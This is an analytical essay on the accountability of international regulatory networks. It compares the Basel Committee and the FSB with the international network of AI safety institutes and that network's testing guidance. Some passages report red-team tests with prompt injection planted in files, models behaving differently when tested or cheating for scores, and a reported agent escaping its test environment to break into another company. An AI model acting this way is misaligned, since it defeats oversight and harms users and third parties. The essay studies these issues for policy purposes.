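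A democrat can object that being able to criticise a decision is different from having power over it. Buchanan and Keohane leave sanctions mainly to national legislatures, which brings back the inequality between countries. Congress can put pressure on the Committee if it learns something alarming, while a legislature in a non-member country can do little except decline the standard. Buchanan and Keohane would answer that legitimacy is a minimum standard, less demanding than justice, and that an institution can deserve support while people push it to improve. That answer is reasonable for a body that is improving, but less reassuring if the body treats meeting the minimum as a reason to stop.

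### Frank bargaining and the risk of smaller groups

The objection that openness could make networks worse applies to all five positions. Buchanan and Keohane cite the political scientist David Stasavage, who argues that negotiators who bargain in public are tempted to posture. A regulator whose opening position is public may fear that voters or banks will call any concession a surrender. Barr and Miller add that a small, closed group makes it easier for the countries that matter most in finance to reach deals, and that the trust its members build is useful in a crisis.

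Evidence from the Federal Reserve suggests that publishing transcripts has both good and bad effects. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) used software to compare what members discussed in its interest-rate meetings before and after it agreed in 1993 to publish the transcripts. They found that newer members prepared more thoroughly but also conformed more, and judged the overall effect to be positive. Negotiators from the Basel Committee's 28 jurisdictions might react differently, because the Federal Reserve's members shared one national mandate.

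Buchanan and Keohane would start from a strong presumption of openness and let an institution argue for exceptions. They argue that public debate can correct the harm done by too much openness, but the public cannot respond democratically to decisions it never hears about. Releasing members' positions some years after a deal would protect most of a network's bargaining but would not help anyone who wanted to change the result at the time.

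Stricter procedure carries a second danger. Barr and Miller warn that overly demanding requirements may push negotiators into still more informal settings, with less participation than before. The bilateral agreement of 1987 shows that a smaller group can act first and bring the others along. Moving to such a setting would also fit the pattern Benvenisti and Downs describe, in which a powerful state changes the forum when the old one stops suiting it.

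The record so far gives only modest support to the fear that stricter procedures would drive members to negotiate elsewhere. The Committee's members kept using it after it admitted more countries and made consultation compulsory, and they agreed the final Basel III package there. Outsiders cannot tell how much they settled beforehand in smaller meetings. Members might also react differently to heavier burdens than consultation, such as a duty to publish negotiating positions or defend the standard in court. These uncertainties are a reason to tighten procedures step by step, but a poor reason to leave them alone, since the same argument would have counted against the consultations that the Committee now runs routinely.

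### Disagreements about facts and about values

Much of the dispute would shrink if researchers had better evidence on a few questions.

| Question | Whose argument depends on it | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| How much does refusing a standard cost a small country? | Slaughter, Benvenisti | Borrowing costs and market access of countries that refused, compared with similar ones that did not |
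| Do officials use networks to get past their legislatures? | Barr and Miller, Benvenisti | Negotiating records, set beside what the same officials told their parliaments |
| Would regulators have adopted similar rules anyway? | Verdier | Domestic plans that existed before the international talks |
| Do wider membership and consultation improve standards? | Alexander | Comparisons across several networks and periods |
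| Does stricter procedure push talks elsewhere? | Barr and Miller | Records of bilateral and small-group meetings before and after a reform |

How much a country loses by refusing a network's standards matters most, because Slaughter and Benvenisti would draw opposite conclusions from the answer, and it could in principle change their minds. Existing evidence suggests that the loss varies with a country's size and its dependence on foreign finance, so each of them is right about some countries. The question about legislatures is hard to answer mainly because the networks keep the relevant papers private. Benvenisti's side can fairly complain about this secrecy, though it does not prove evasion.

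The Committee's history does not confirm Alexander's claim that a more accountable process would produce better standards. The claim is attractive because, if it were true, regulators would not have to choose between fairness and effectiveness. But Basel II was developed much more openly than the 1988 accord and turned out worse in important respects. Alexander could reply that the process was open mainly to banks, and that supervisors from poorer countries still had no vote. Two accords are too few to settle whether accountability improves standards.

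Other disagreements would remain even if all the facts were known. Hubble and his critics could agree on every fact about the Federal Reserve and still differ over how far voters should control bank regulation. Verdier's concern with results leaves open whether preventing crises can make up for giving people no say in the rules they live under. Buchanan and Keohane think an institution must take account of everyone it affects, and someone who believes that officials owe their duties to their own citizens can reject that without making a factual mistake.

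"Democratic deficit" fits the complaints of voters in member countries better than those of voters in excluded ones. An American or German voter has a legislature that can reject a Basel standard, so for her the phrase mostly describes poor oversight, which that legislature could improve. Nigeria has no seat on the Basel Committee, though the Committee's standards shape what Nigerian banks pay to borrow abroad. A Nigerian voter's complaint is that the Committee excludes her country, and more democracy at home would not change that.

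## What is the international network of AI safety institutes, and what has it done?

The AI network is younger and smaller than the financial bodies. It has ten members, and its record starts in November 2024. The members are government offices that test advanced AI models, mostly the large language models behind chatbots. So far they have published three joint tests, eight agreed principles for testing and one guidance document. They do not set rules for AI companies.

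### What an AI safety institute does

The UK and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) lists the British institute's work as evaluations, research and international coordination. In an evaluation, staff give a model tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a computer system, and measure how well it does them. Evaluations are most useful before a model's release, while the company can still fix what the testers find. But nobody outside the company can test an unreleased model without the company's cooperation.

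Most institutes have no legal power to make companies cooperate. British ministers created the UK's institute without legislation (Rost, 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*). It cannot make a company hand over a model, change it or delay its release. If a company refuses access, no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament. The American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. It also tests companies' models by agreement.

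The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the exception because the EU's AI Act gives it powers over companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. It can demand documents and run its own evaluations. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or €15m if that is higher. The British institute, which belongs to the same network, can only ask companies to cooperate.

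### From Seoul to San Francisco

The network grew out of the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, the second in a series of international AI summits that began in Britain. On 21 May, ten countries and the EU released the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, in which they expressed a shared wish to connect their institutes but did not create an organisation.

The institutes launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) names four priorities:

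- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI
- common practices for testing models
- shared approaches to interpreting the results
- the inclusion of countries at all levels of development

The commitments are loose even by the standards of soft law. The members "plan" or "intend" to do things, often "as appropriate", and the text lists joint tests only as something the work on testing "may include".

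The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement but have no seats of their own, although the AI Office represents the EU as a whole. Kenya, the only African member, did not sign the statement. No Latin American or Middle Eastern country is a member.

India is also not a member, although the members planned to meet at its AI Impact Summit in February 2026 and have tested models in Hindi and Telugu.

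China is the most important country missing from the network, because its companies make some of the strongest models outside the United States. When the network started, China had no obvious counterpart to the institutes. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* mentions a Chinese "AI Safety Network" that some people treated as an equivalent, but reports little government involvement and little published information. Several Chinese institutions have since formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they present abroad as a counterpart to the institutes. The obstacle now is probably political, since NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says one purpose of American participation is to "counter authoritarian influence".

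### Three joint tests

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of each member's role in the joint tests, drawn from the published reports.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What members tested | General knowledge, made-up answers and skill in several languages | Safety in ten languages; cybersecurity | AI agents: data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity |
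| Leaders | United States, UK and Singapore | Singapore, for the language tests | Singapore and the UK |
| American part | Joint leader | Unclear (see below) | None |

The November 2024 exercise was a pilot, completed in time for the launch in San Francisco. The three institutes tested Llama 3.1, a model that the American company Meta lets anyone download, and learned that small differences in test setup could change the result. The pilot included results for Swahili and Yoruba, but Adan and colleagues found no record of an African institution taking part in that analysis.

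Singapore's institute ran all the February 2025 language tests on its own platform, wrote the guide for the people who marked the answers and led the analysis. The testers put harmful requests to two models in ten languages, including English, French, Farsi and Kiswahili. Both models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. In Kiswahili, for example, a model sometimes gave a warning but then provided part of the harmful instructions.

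The July 2025 exercise dealt with agents, which are AI systems that can use tools such as a web browser or an email account to carry out a task in several steps. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine members tested two models on leaks of sensitive information and on fraud. They adapted most of the tasks from public collections. The listed sources add up to 158 tasks, 79 for each risk, and Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks.

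In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, and the agent passed only if it refused. In others the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a planted instruction, such as an order to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent failed if it obeyed the planted instruction or refused the innocent request. A third type, used only to test for leaks, gave the agent an unclear request, such as to message someone whose name matched several contacts. A good agent would ask which contact the user meant. All the tools were simulated.

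Two other models marked each attempt as a pass or a fail. People then marked the same attempts, and the institutes calculated the discrepancy rate, which is the share of attempts on which a model's mark differed from a person's. Adan and colleagues report that the automated marking was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. This is a problem for anyone testing models in these languages, because automated marking makes large tests affordable.

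Seah and colleagues treat the exercise as a study of testing methods and do not name the models. The report therefore helps other testers, but the public cannot use it to find out which company's agent is safer.

The members did not share the work evenly. The lead institutes ran the models in every exercise. Australia ran its own tests in both later exercises, while France, South Korea and the EU AI Office ran tests or variations in the third. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of them. Kenya wrote and translated tasks and marked answers, but Singapore's institute ran Kenya's tasks. Canada is wealthy and had a similar role, so national wealth does not explain the difference. The reports do not show whether either country chose this role, and they may describe the leaders' work more fully than other members'.

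Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found no published exercise later than the one of July 2025.

### The new name and the narrower mandate

CAISI hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025. They renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Two founding institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one became CAISI later that year, a change that FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes as a pivot away from safety under President Trump.

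The members have also changed their mandate, which in 2024 was to help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and to suggest ways of reducing harm. Since the meeting in San Diego, they have described their purpose as strengthening the science of evaluation, so that governments and businesses can trust AI enough to adopt it. The new mandate still leaves room for safety work, because testers need good methods to find dangerous capabilities. But it lets the members avoid questions on which their governments disagree, such as how much risk is acceptable and what a company should do about a bad test result.

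The UK government said the network changed its name because of its long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, but did not say which member had proposed the change. The new name suits the American government's preferences well, but Britain dropped the word "safety" before the United States did, so the change may not have needed much American pressure.

### Principles and guidance

The members published their first shared conclusions in February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight areas of agreement. Most are basic scientific practices, such as deciding what to measure before starting, describing methods well enough for others to repeat the test, checking results for errors, and stating how uncertain they are. The members also agreed that testers should consider different languages and cultures, which was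 the subject of the second exercise.

The members left five questions open, including how far testers should publish methods that could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability, and whether every test should start from a theory of how the model could cause harm. They also disagreed about how flexible a standard report template should be. They agreed that testers should test complete products, such as customer service assistants, but not on how to do so.

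Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine learning conference, and completed the guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test models they did not build, and covers automated tests, in which software marks the answers. It builds on a draft that NIST had opened to public comment until the end of March.

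Much of the advice is about avoiding misleading scores. Testers can often improve a model's performance by rewording the questions or changing its settings, but if they do this on the same questions that produce the final score, the score will be too high. The guidance therefore recommends splitting the questions. With a set of 1,000, a tester might use up to five for a first look, 700 to 800 for adjustments, and the remaining 200 to 300 only once, for the final result. The guidance also warns that models may look up the answers online, or behave differently when something in the question suggests a test. Finally, it recommends that testers who use a model as a judge check a sample of its verdicts against those of people. The results in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili show that this check is necessary.

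The guidance covers only existing tests, and does not explain how to build new ones or interpret the results. It also excludes attempts to break through a model's safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of whether a model makes it easier for people to do harm. Governments would most need these methods to judge the gravest risks. In the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), members promise further guidance, particularly on agents.

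Individual members have meanwhile published their own answers to the open questions. Canada's institute argues that testers should share as much as possible but withhold material such as test questions about chemical or biological weapons. France's institute advises testers with little money to first work out which decision their results could change. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), lists the EU AI Office and Singapore's institute as the other contributors to the series. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources summarises the guidance online in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) and says that Australia's institute contributed to the text.

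### How the network runs itself

The mission statement contains no decision rule and does not provide for a secretariat, a budget, published minutes or a procedure for admitting members. The announcements of December 2025, February 2026 and July 2026 do not add any of these. The FSB and the Basel Committee, by contrast, each have a published charter.

Members have disclosed a few details of the network's organisation in passing. The UK is coordinator for 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute, which said it would use the role to turn the shared principles into detailed guidance. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) refers to a "Directors' meeting" in San Diego, which indicates that the members' directors meet. People from industry joined the discussions there, and companies and civil society groups attended in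 Seoul. The public summaries record where members agreed and which questions they left open, but do not attribute views to particular countries.

Funding is visible only for individual members. The Greek news site Reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία* puts the British institute's annual budget at about £66m. Members presumably pay for the joint work from their own budgets, which would help explain why a few institutes ran most of the tests.

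### Whether the United States has withdrawn

Rost wrote in April 2026 that the United States had withdrawn from joint testing, and that this made the network's coordinating function "increasingly nominal". The July 2026 guidance still lists the United States among the ten members.

Rost is mostly right about the tests. The United States helped to lead the pilot but took no part in the third exercise, in July 2025. Sources conflict on whether it joined the second. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) lists nine participants in the language tests, not including the United States, while Adan and colleagues count the country as absent only from the third exercise. They may have counted American participation in the cybersecurity tests of February 2025. The word "withdrawal" suggests a broken promise, but the mission statement had not promised any joint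 tests.

The wider claim is wrong, or at least out of date. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting in December 2025, and NIST published its own account of the agreed principles on 13 February 2026. The July 2026 guidance relies on NIST's draft throughout and refers readers to a joint paper by the British and American institutes on analysing test records. The United States therefore stopped joint testing but remained an active member and strongly influenced the written guidance. Joint testing seems to have lapsed for all members after July 2025, so the United States probably missed no joint exercises in 2026.

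American participation looks conditional. NIST says CAISI takes part in the network partly to "advocate for U.S. interests", and CAISI's own position is uncertain. In June 2026 some American officials thought a new executive order had given its work to another group, and its freedom to publish test results was in doubt, according to Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

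### The American block on early access

The network also depends on the United States because American companies make most of the leading models. The joint tests largely avoided this dependence by using models that anyone can download, but an institute that wants to examine a new American model before its release cannot.

In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with Britain's institute until the US government had tested them. According to Mint's summary of the report, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners, and that it had followed this policy with every new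 frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose article Business Standard republished as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Neither official was named, and both articles describe a request, not a legal order.

The effect was already visible that month, when Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee in writing that the institute had no access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said that the model was available only to a set of American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. De Zoete added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so it had not lost all early access. But that test took place before the request became public,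 so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would have done next.

The block lasted a few weeks after the public learned of it. On 11 October the Telegraph, a British newspaper, reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position. Rozen's Reuters report, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, notes that spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that when Bloomberg asked him how durable the arrangement was, he said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but he was confident that the institute could test the latest models.

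None of these reports says the network had a role in imposing or lifting the block. Two governments settled the matter between themselves, and the Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying. NDTV Profit describes the result as preferential access for the British institute. The reports do not mention the other members, so the institutes in Canada, Japan or Kenya have no assurance of similar treatment.

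## Could the AI network come to bind without being accountable?

A Basel standard has no legal force, but most banks end up following it because of the pressures around it. The AI network has few of those pressures behind it so far. It also played no known part in the dispute over British access to American models, so it seems an unlikely source of binding rules.

| Pressure | In finance | AI network, late 2026 |
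|---|---|---|
| Commitment to implement | Basel members promise to adopt standards on a timetable | Absent: members only "plan" or "intend" to cooperate |
| Graded assessment | Peer reviewers grade each member's rules | Absent: outside groups assess companies, not members |
| Peer review | FSB members must undergo it | Absent: the joint tests examined models, not institutes |
| Reference in domestic law | British regulators must "have regard to" Basel standards | Emerging: laws and codes refer to standards and best practice in general terms |
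| Market demand | Investors and foreign regulators look for Basel ratios | Emerging: developers need outside evaluators, who need recognised methods |

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science have made no commitments they could fail to meet, so nobody can grade their compliance. If Kenya's institute ignored the network's July 2026 guide, Kenya would break no commitment.

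The closest thing to a grading scheme covers companies. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, compares how thoroughly eight developers try to bring out their models' full abilities in tests. Three of the eight (DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud) are Chinese, and China's government is not a member of the network.

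Advice to testers could also become binding in fewer steps than a bank rule does. A Basel standard reaches a bank only after a national authority adopts it, usually after a consultation, and defenders of financial networks rely heavily on that step in their arguments. Advice on testing can pass straight from the network to private evaluators, auditors and their customers. By the time a law refers to "best practice", the industry may already have settled what the phrase means.

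### The EU code and its Appendix 3

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI (GPAI) models pose "systemic risks", such as making large cyber attacks easier. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) offers one way to meet those duties. Companies don't have to sign it, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they may show compliance by other appropriate methods. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the code's safety chapter may shape what people expect of AI developers worldwide.

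Appendix 3 of that chapter requires signatories to test models with "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts. Internal validity means a result is accurate for the test itself, for instance because the model did not see the questions during training. External validity means the result is a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Reproducibility means other people can run the same test and get consistent results.

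The code's glossary lists using "technical model evaluation standards" as one way to show reproducibility. Signatories also recognise in the code's opening principles that they "may be able to rely on international standards" where these cover the same ground. A developer could cite the network's guide under either phrase, and the AI Office could accept it. The code could not have named the guide, which came out a year later. At present only the guide cites the code, in a footnote that refers to the code's Appendix 3.

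The network's guide fits the code poorly in places. Appendix 3 calls for "state-of-the-art" techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, and the glossary defines the state of the art as something that "goes beyond best practice". A company that followed the network's best practice exactly might therefore still fall short of the code on this point. The code also exempts quick checks between full assessments from Appendix 3, and gives automated evaluations, the guide's subject, as an example of such checks. The appendix still applies when automated tests form part of a full assessment.

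The guide also has competitors. In May 2025, two months before the final code came out, the American research institute RAND published *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations*, which collects practices that may promote the same three qualities. The network's own guide refers readers to it for advice on studies with human participants.

The Commission's position is more troubling than the guide's wording, because its AI Office belongs to the network that agreed the guide and also enforces the AI Act. If it fined a company for ignoring the guide, it would be applying a text it had helped to write in private. Insurers complained of a similar overlap when American officials sat on both the FSB and the domestic council. The company could ask the Court of Justice to review the fine, and the judges could decide whether the Commission had read the Act correctly. But they could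 not rule on whether the network had made the guide properly, because the guide is not an act of an EU institution.

### State laws in California and Illinois

California's *SB 53*, a 2025 statute, requires large developers to publish a framework for their most advanced models that describes how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The requirement covers developers with annual revenue above $500m, according to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin.

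The word "describes" requires a developer to explain its approach to outside standards, but not to adopt any particular one. The guide is also hard to place among the three categories. It comes from an international group, but "international standards" usually refers to the products of bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, which adopt them through formal procedures. It offers best practices, but government institutes, not the industry, agreed on them.

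SB 53 could also give the network's work legal effect through its definitions. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update them, including that of a "frontier model", in line with "widely accepted national and international standards". The network has not defined such a model for legal purposes, and the legislature would have to approve any change, so this route is slower and more public.

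A company's own promises are a stronger route to making the network's guidance binding. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1m per violation. If a developer chose to promise in its framework to follow the network's advisory guide, the state's attorney general could enforce that promise.

Ready-made wording makes such promises more likely. METR (2025), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, published a template for company frameworks and marked the passages it derived from the EU code. One of these is a promise to maintain standards of internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. If a developer copied that line into its Californian framework, a phrase from a voluntary European code would become enforceable in California, although no Californian legislator had chosen it.

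Audits could add to the pressure. Two California bills of 2025 dealt with auditing: SB 813, in its original form, proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors. In Illinois, SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. Auditors who have to check a company against recognised practice need a text that lists such practice, and a guide backed by ten governments is an obvious choice. If they check only whether the company kept its own promises, the guide matters only where the company has mentioned it.

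### A hypothetical case

This example is invented, and there is no evidence that any of its steps has happened. A developer hires a small firm to test whether its new model can answer dangerous chemistry questions. The testers reword the questions many times to get the model's best performance. The network's guide advises them to document each round, "including what was changed, why it was changed, and how the change affected results".

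This is sensible advice. If the testers tried 40 versions and reported only one, readers could not tell whether the testers had picked the version that made the model look harmless.

In 2027 an audit firm adds a question to its checklist: "Does the evaluator hold a record of every prompt change, with reasons?" Other firms copy it because auditors like yes-or-no questions. In 2028 the developer's customers want a clean audit, so the developer promises in its published framework that all its evaluations will pass the checklist. From then on, a missing record breaches the framework, and California can seek a penalty.

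Recording a reason for every change becomes impractical when testers let software do the rewording, which the guide also allows. A program might try 5,000 versions overnight. At five minutes per reason, 40 changes take a little over three hours, while 5,000 take about 417 hours, or more than ten working weeks. The reasons would also be worthless, since every one would be that the score went up. A careful tester would save the log automatically and explain the method once, but the checklist doesn't include that option.

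The testers would have nobody to complain to. The audit firm could truthfully answer that it had followed the network's advice, the network that it had only given advice, and the attorney general that the developer had made the promise freely. A court could decide whether the developer had kept its promise, but not whether the advice made sense as a rule. No authority would have had to publish a draft and consider objections at any stage.

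The advice would be easier to scrutinise if a regulator adopted it openly. If the Commission put it into its own guidance, EU judges could examine that guidance, as they did with the banking guidelines in the French case. A national agency that made it a formal rule would normally have to consult first. The private route is riskier because it avoids both court review and consultation.

### Two documents of 2026

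In the same months, the FSB and the AI network each prepared non-binding advice about AI. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* has twelve recommendations for financial firms that use AI.

| | FSB's sound practices | AI network's guide |
|---|---|---|
| Intended readers | Boards and managers of financial firms | Organisations that test other people's models |
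| Who prepared it | A named official led the work, under a committee with a named chair | "Network members"; no lead drafter announced |
| Public comment on the draft | 10 June to 22 July | None announced; NIST took comments on its own earlier draft |
| Meetings with outsiders | Online event on 7 July | Industry and civil society attended meetings in San Diego and Seoul |
| Comments published | 123 responses | None announced |
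| Reply to comments | Overview of responses | None announced |
| Final text | 15 October | July |
| Who can revise it | The FSB, through its usual procedures | Presumably the members together; no published procedure |

The FSB (2026) named the people responsible when it opened the consultation. Ho Hern Shin of Singapore's central bank led the work, and Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve chaired the committee that oversaw it. The FSB stressed that the practices were "not intended to establish an international standard". A body can therefore consult on a text that it doesn't intend to be binding, so the AI network can't justify a closed process by saying that its guide is only advice.

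The FSB's process had flaws. The consultation lasted six weeks instead of the usual 60 days because the FSB was on an accelerated timetable for the US presidency of the G20. The FSB (2026) asked whether the practices were flexible enough for newer kinds of AI and whether its definitions were clear, but in asking this it assumed that the general approach was settled. The FSB (2026) held its online event partly to gather early opinions.

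Respondents to the FSB's draft include large banks, trade associations, technology firms and at least 16 individuals (FSB, 2026). The campaign groups Better Markets and Finance Watch also replied, but industry bodies far outnumber them. Another respondent was Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a public agency whose manual on testing AI applications is cited several times in the AI network's guide. The agency could therefore comment on the FSB's draft through a formal procedure that the AI network did not offer to anyone else.

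The comments seem to have had some effect. Reuters reported, in CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, that the FSB had strengthened its advice on AI agents, partly because of the feedback. The FSB now advises firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. It also dropped a line telling firms to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and warned instead that agents do not reason like humans. Outsiders can compare the two versions and read the FSB's overview of the responses to judge how far it listened.

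Firms expect the FSB's sound practices for AI adoption to matter, although nobody has to follow them. Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* describes them as practices that firms "can consider adopting". But another law firm's briefing, Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), predicts that they will probably influence supervisors and advises firms to compare their own arrangements with them. The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body for large banks, seems to have expected the same. Its *Response to Consultation* asked the FSB to keep to general principles and warned against transposing the practices and case studies.

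It is harder to establish who wrote the AI network's guide. The guide credits "the work of Network members" as a whole. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources says that Australia's institute contributed, but not what it did. The guide's pages are marked "OFFICIAL", a security label that the British and Australian governments both use. Britain coordinates the network, so British officials probably edited the final version.

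The guide's content is a better clue to who shaped it. It draws on NIST's draft and the British institute's published method for splitting test questions, and for more detail it mostly refers readers to American, British and Singaporean official documents. NIST had already said in February that the members' early consensus reflected much of the American institute's own work. The three countries that ran most of the joint tests therefore also seem to have supplied most of the advice. This is not surprising, since they have the most experience, but evaluators in other countries will be learning to test as they do.

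NIST's comment period gave outsiders some opportunity to object, since the guide borrows so much from NIST's draft, and this counts in the network's favour. But the comment period did not cover what the members changed or added afterwards, and a person in Nairobi or Seoul would have had to realise that an American agency's consultation was the place to comment on an international text.

### Whether to fear its power or its weakness

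The network could become a rule-maker that answers to nobody. Some of the conditions for this are present. Laws and codes contain open-ended references, auditors will need criteria, and the network's officials have no published decision rule. The EU code's drafters spent nine months on several rounds of text, with comments from companies, civil society and independent experts. If the Commission used the network's guide to interpret the code, it would bring in a text that had received much less scrutiny. Engineers may also scrutinize such advice less than banks scrutinize capital rules, because a single line in a testing guide rarely costs anyone billions. The advice could then become normal practice before anyone thought to object.

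For now, though, nobody has to follow the guide, and the companies with the most at stake have the staff and money to defend other methods. Much of the advice, such as reporting how uncertain test results are, is also hard to object to.

The opposite worry is that the network is too weak to matter, and events in 2026 support it. According to CNA, an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment in July and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. That month, the network finished a guide that leaves tests of agents for later. The guide does advise testers to switch off internet access where they don't need it and to isolate test environments carefully, but this advice appears in a passage about models that cheat to get higher scores.

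As in finance, the network could constrain the weak more than the strong. A leading developer can ignore the guide or cite its own research. But a small testing firm in a country outside the network needs its customers' trust, and the simplest way to earn it is to follow the text that ten governments endorse. The guide's drafters acknowledge that such firms have little money and leave open which parts they should do first. If auditors demanded every part, the cost would fall mainly on firms whose governments are outside the network.

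On present evidence, the network's weakness is a larger problem than the risk that it will bind without being accountable, because people already rely on tests that no government has agreed how to do safely. But simply giving the network more authority would increase that risk, because its members would be writing rules without disclosing how they draft them and without the procedures they lack now.

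### The scientists' call for an international body

On 13 October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter asking for an international body. According to *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), the Azerbaijani news agency Report's version of a Reuters story, the body would set standards for containing AI models capable of serious cyber attacks. It would also keep a registry of significant security incidents, which it should eventually make public. The letter asks developers to keep such models physically disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight.

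The signatories think voluntary commitments are not enough. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed an accord at the White House the month before, with no formal means of enforcement. The signatories want organisations to adopt strict containment at once, while governments work on a more formal system. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had told Reuters a few days earlier that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. The Act covers models offered in the EU, so it would do less about an incident in a laboratory elsewhere.

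The AI network would be a poor choice to run such a body alone, because the signatories' demand applies to organisations that develop or test these models, and several of the network's members are testers. Those members would set containment rules for their own laboratories and decide whether their own accidents were serious enough to register. The FSB has the same conflict of interest when it evaluates its own reforms, but an escaped model could do harm before any evaluation began.

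The registry would need careful procedures because an entry could in effect punish a company without any legal decision. The FATF's grey list shows how much harm a publication can do when banks and investors act on it. If the body named a developer, customers might leave and insurers might raise their prices the same day. The developer should therefore be able to see the entry before publication, correct mistakes, and appeal to someone outside the body. The insurers on the FSB's list had none of these protections. Delaying publication would also be useful when an entry described an unrepaired weakness, since the description would help attackers. But the body would need a fixed limit on the delay, perhaps a year, or companies would keep finding reasons to ask for more time.

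The body could consult the public on most containment standards, such as when to disconnect a model or who must approve a test, but publishing every technical detail would help people who want to break in. The body could let independent specialists with security clearance read the confidential parts and publish an opinion on them.

In Bovens's terms, the body would also need a forum that could do something about its mistakes. If it could only recommend, national parliaments might serve as that forum, with regular reports from the body and an independent evaluation office like the IMF's. If it could order a laboratory to stop a test, governments would need to give it that power by treaty or statute, define its limits, and name a court or tribunal to review its orders. Otherwise a powerful government could tell its companies to ignore the orders while smaller countries complied. Countries without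 AI companies should also have a vote, because an escaped model could target their hospitals and power stations.

### Safeguards the network could afford now

The network appears to have no staff of its own, so copying the FSB's procedures in full would take up much of the time its members have for substantive work. A few less time-consuming steps would clear up most of what is obscure about its texts.

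| Safeguard | Cost |
|---|---|
| A short public charter, with a decision rule and a way for countries to join | Members must agree whether one of them can block a text |
| The lead institutes' names, a version number and a list of changes for each guide | A few hours per guide; the lead institutes take the blame for mistakes |
| Six weeks of public comment on drafts, with a published reply | Later publication, and staff time to read the comments |
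| Funding for members with small budgets to help lead the work | Money from the richer members, and some slower projects |

Naming the lead institutes and numbering the versions would be easiest to defend. The guide already advises evaluators to number the versions of their tests and record what they changed, so the members would only be applying their own advice to their own texts. Signatories of the EU code must likewise give each update of their safety framework a version number and explain the changes.

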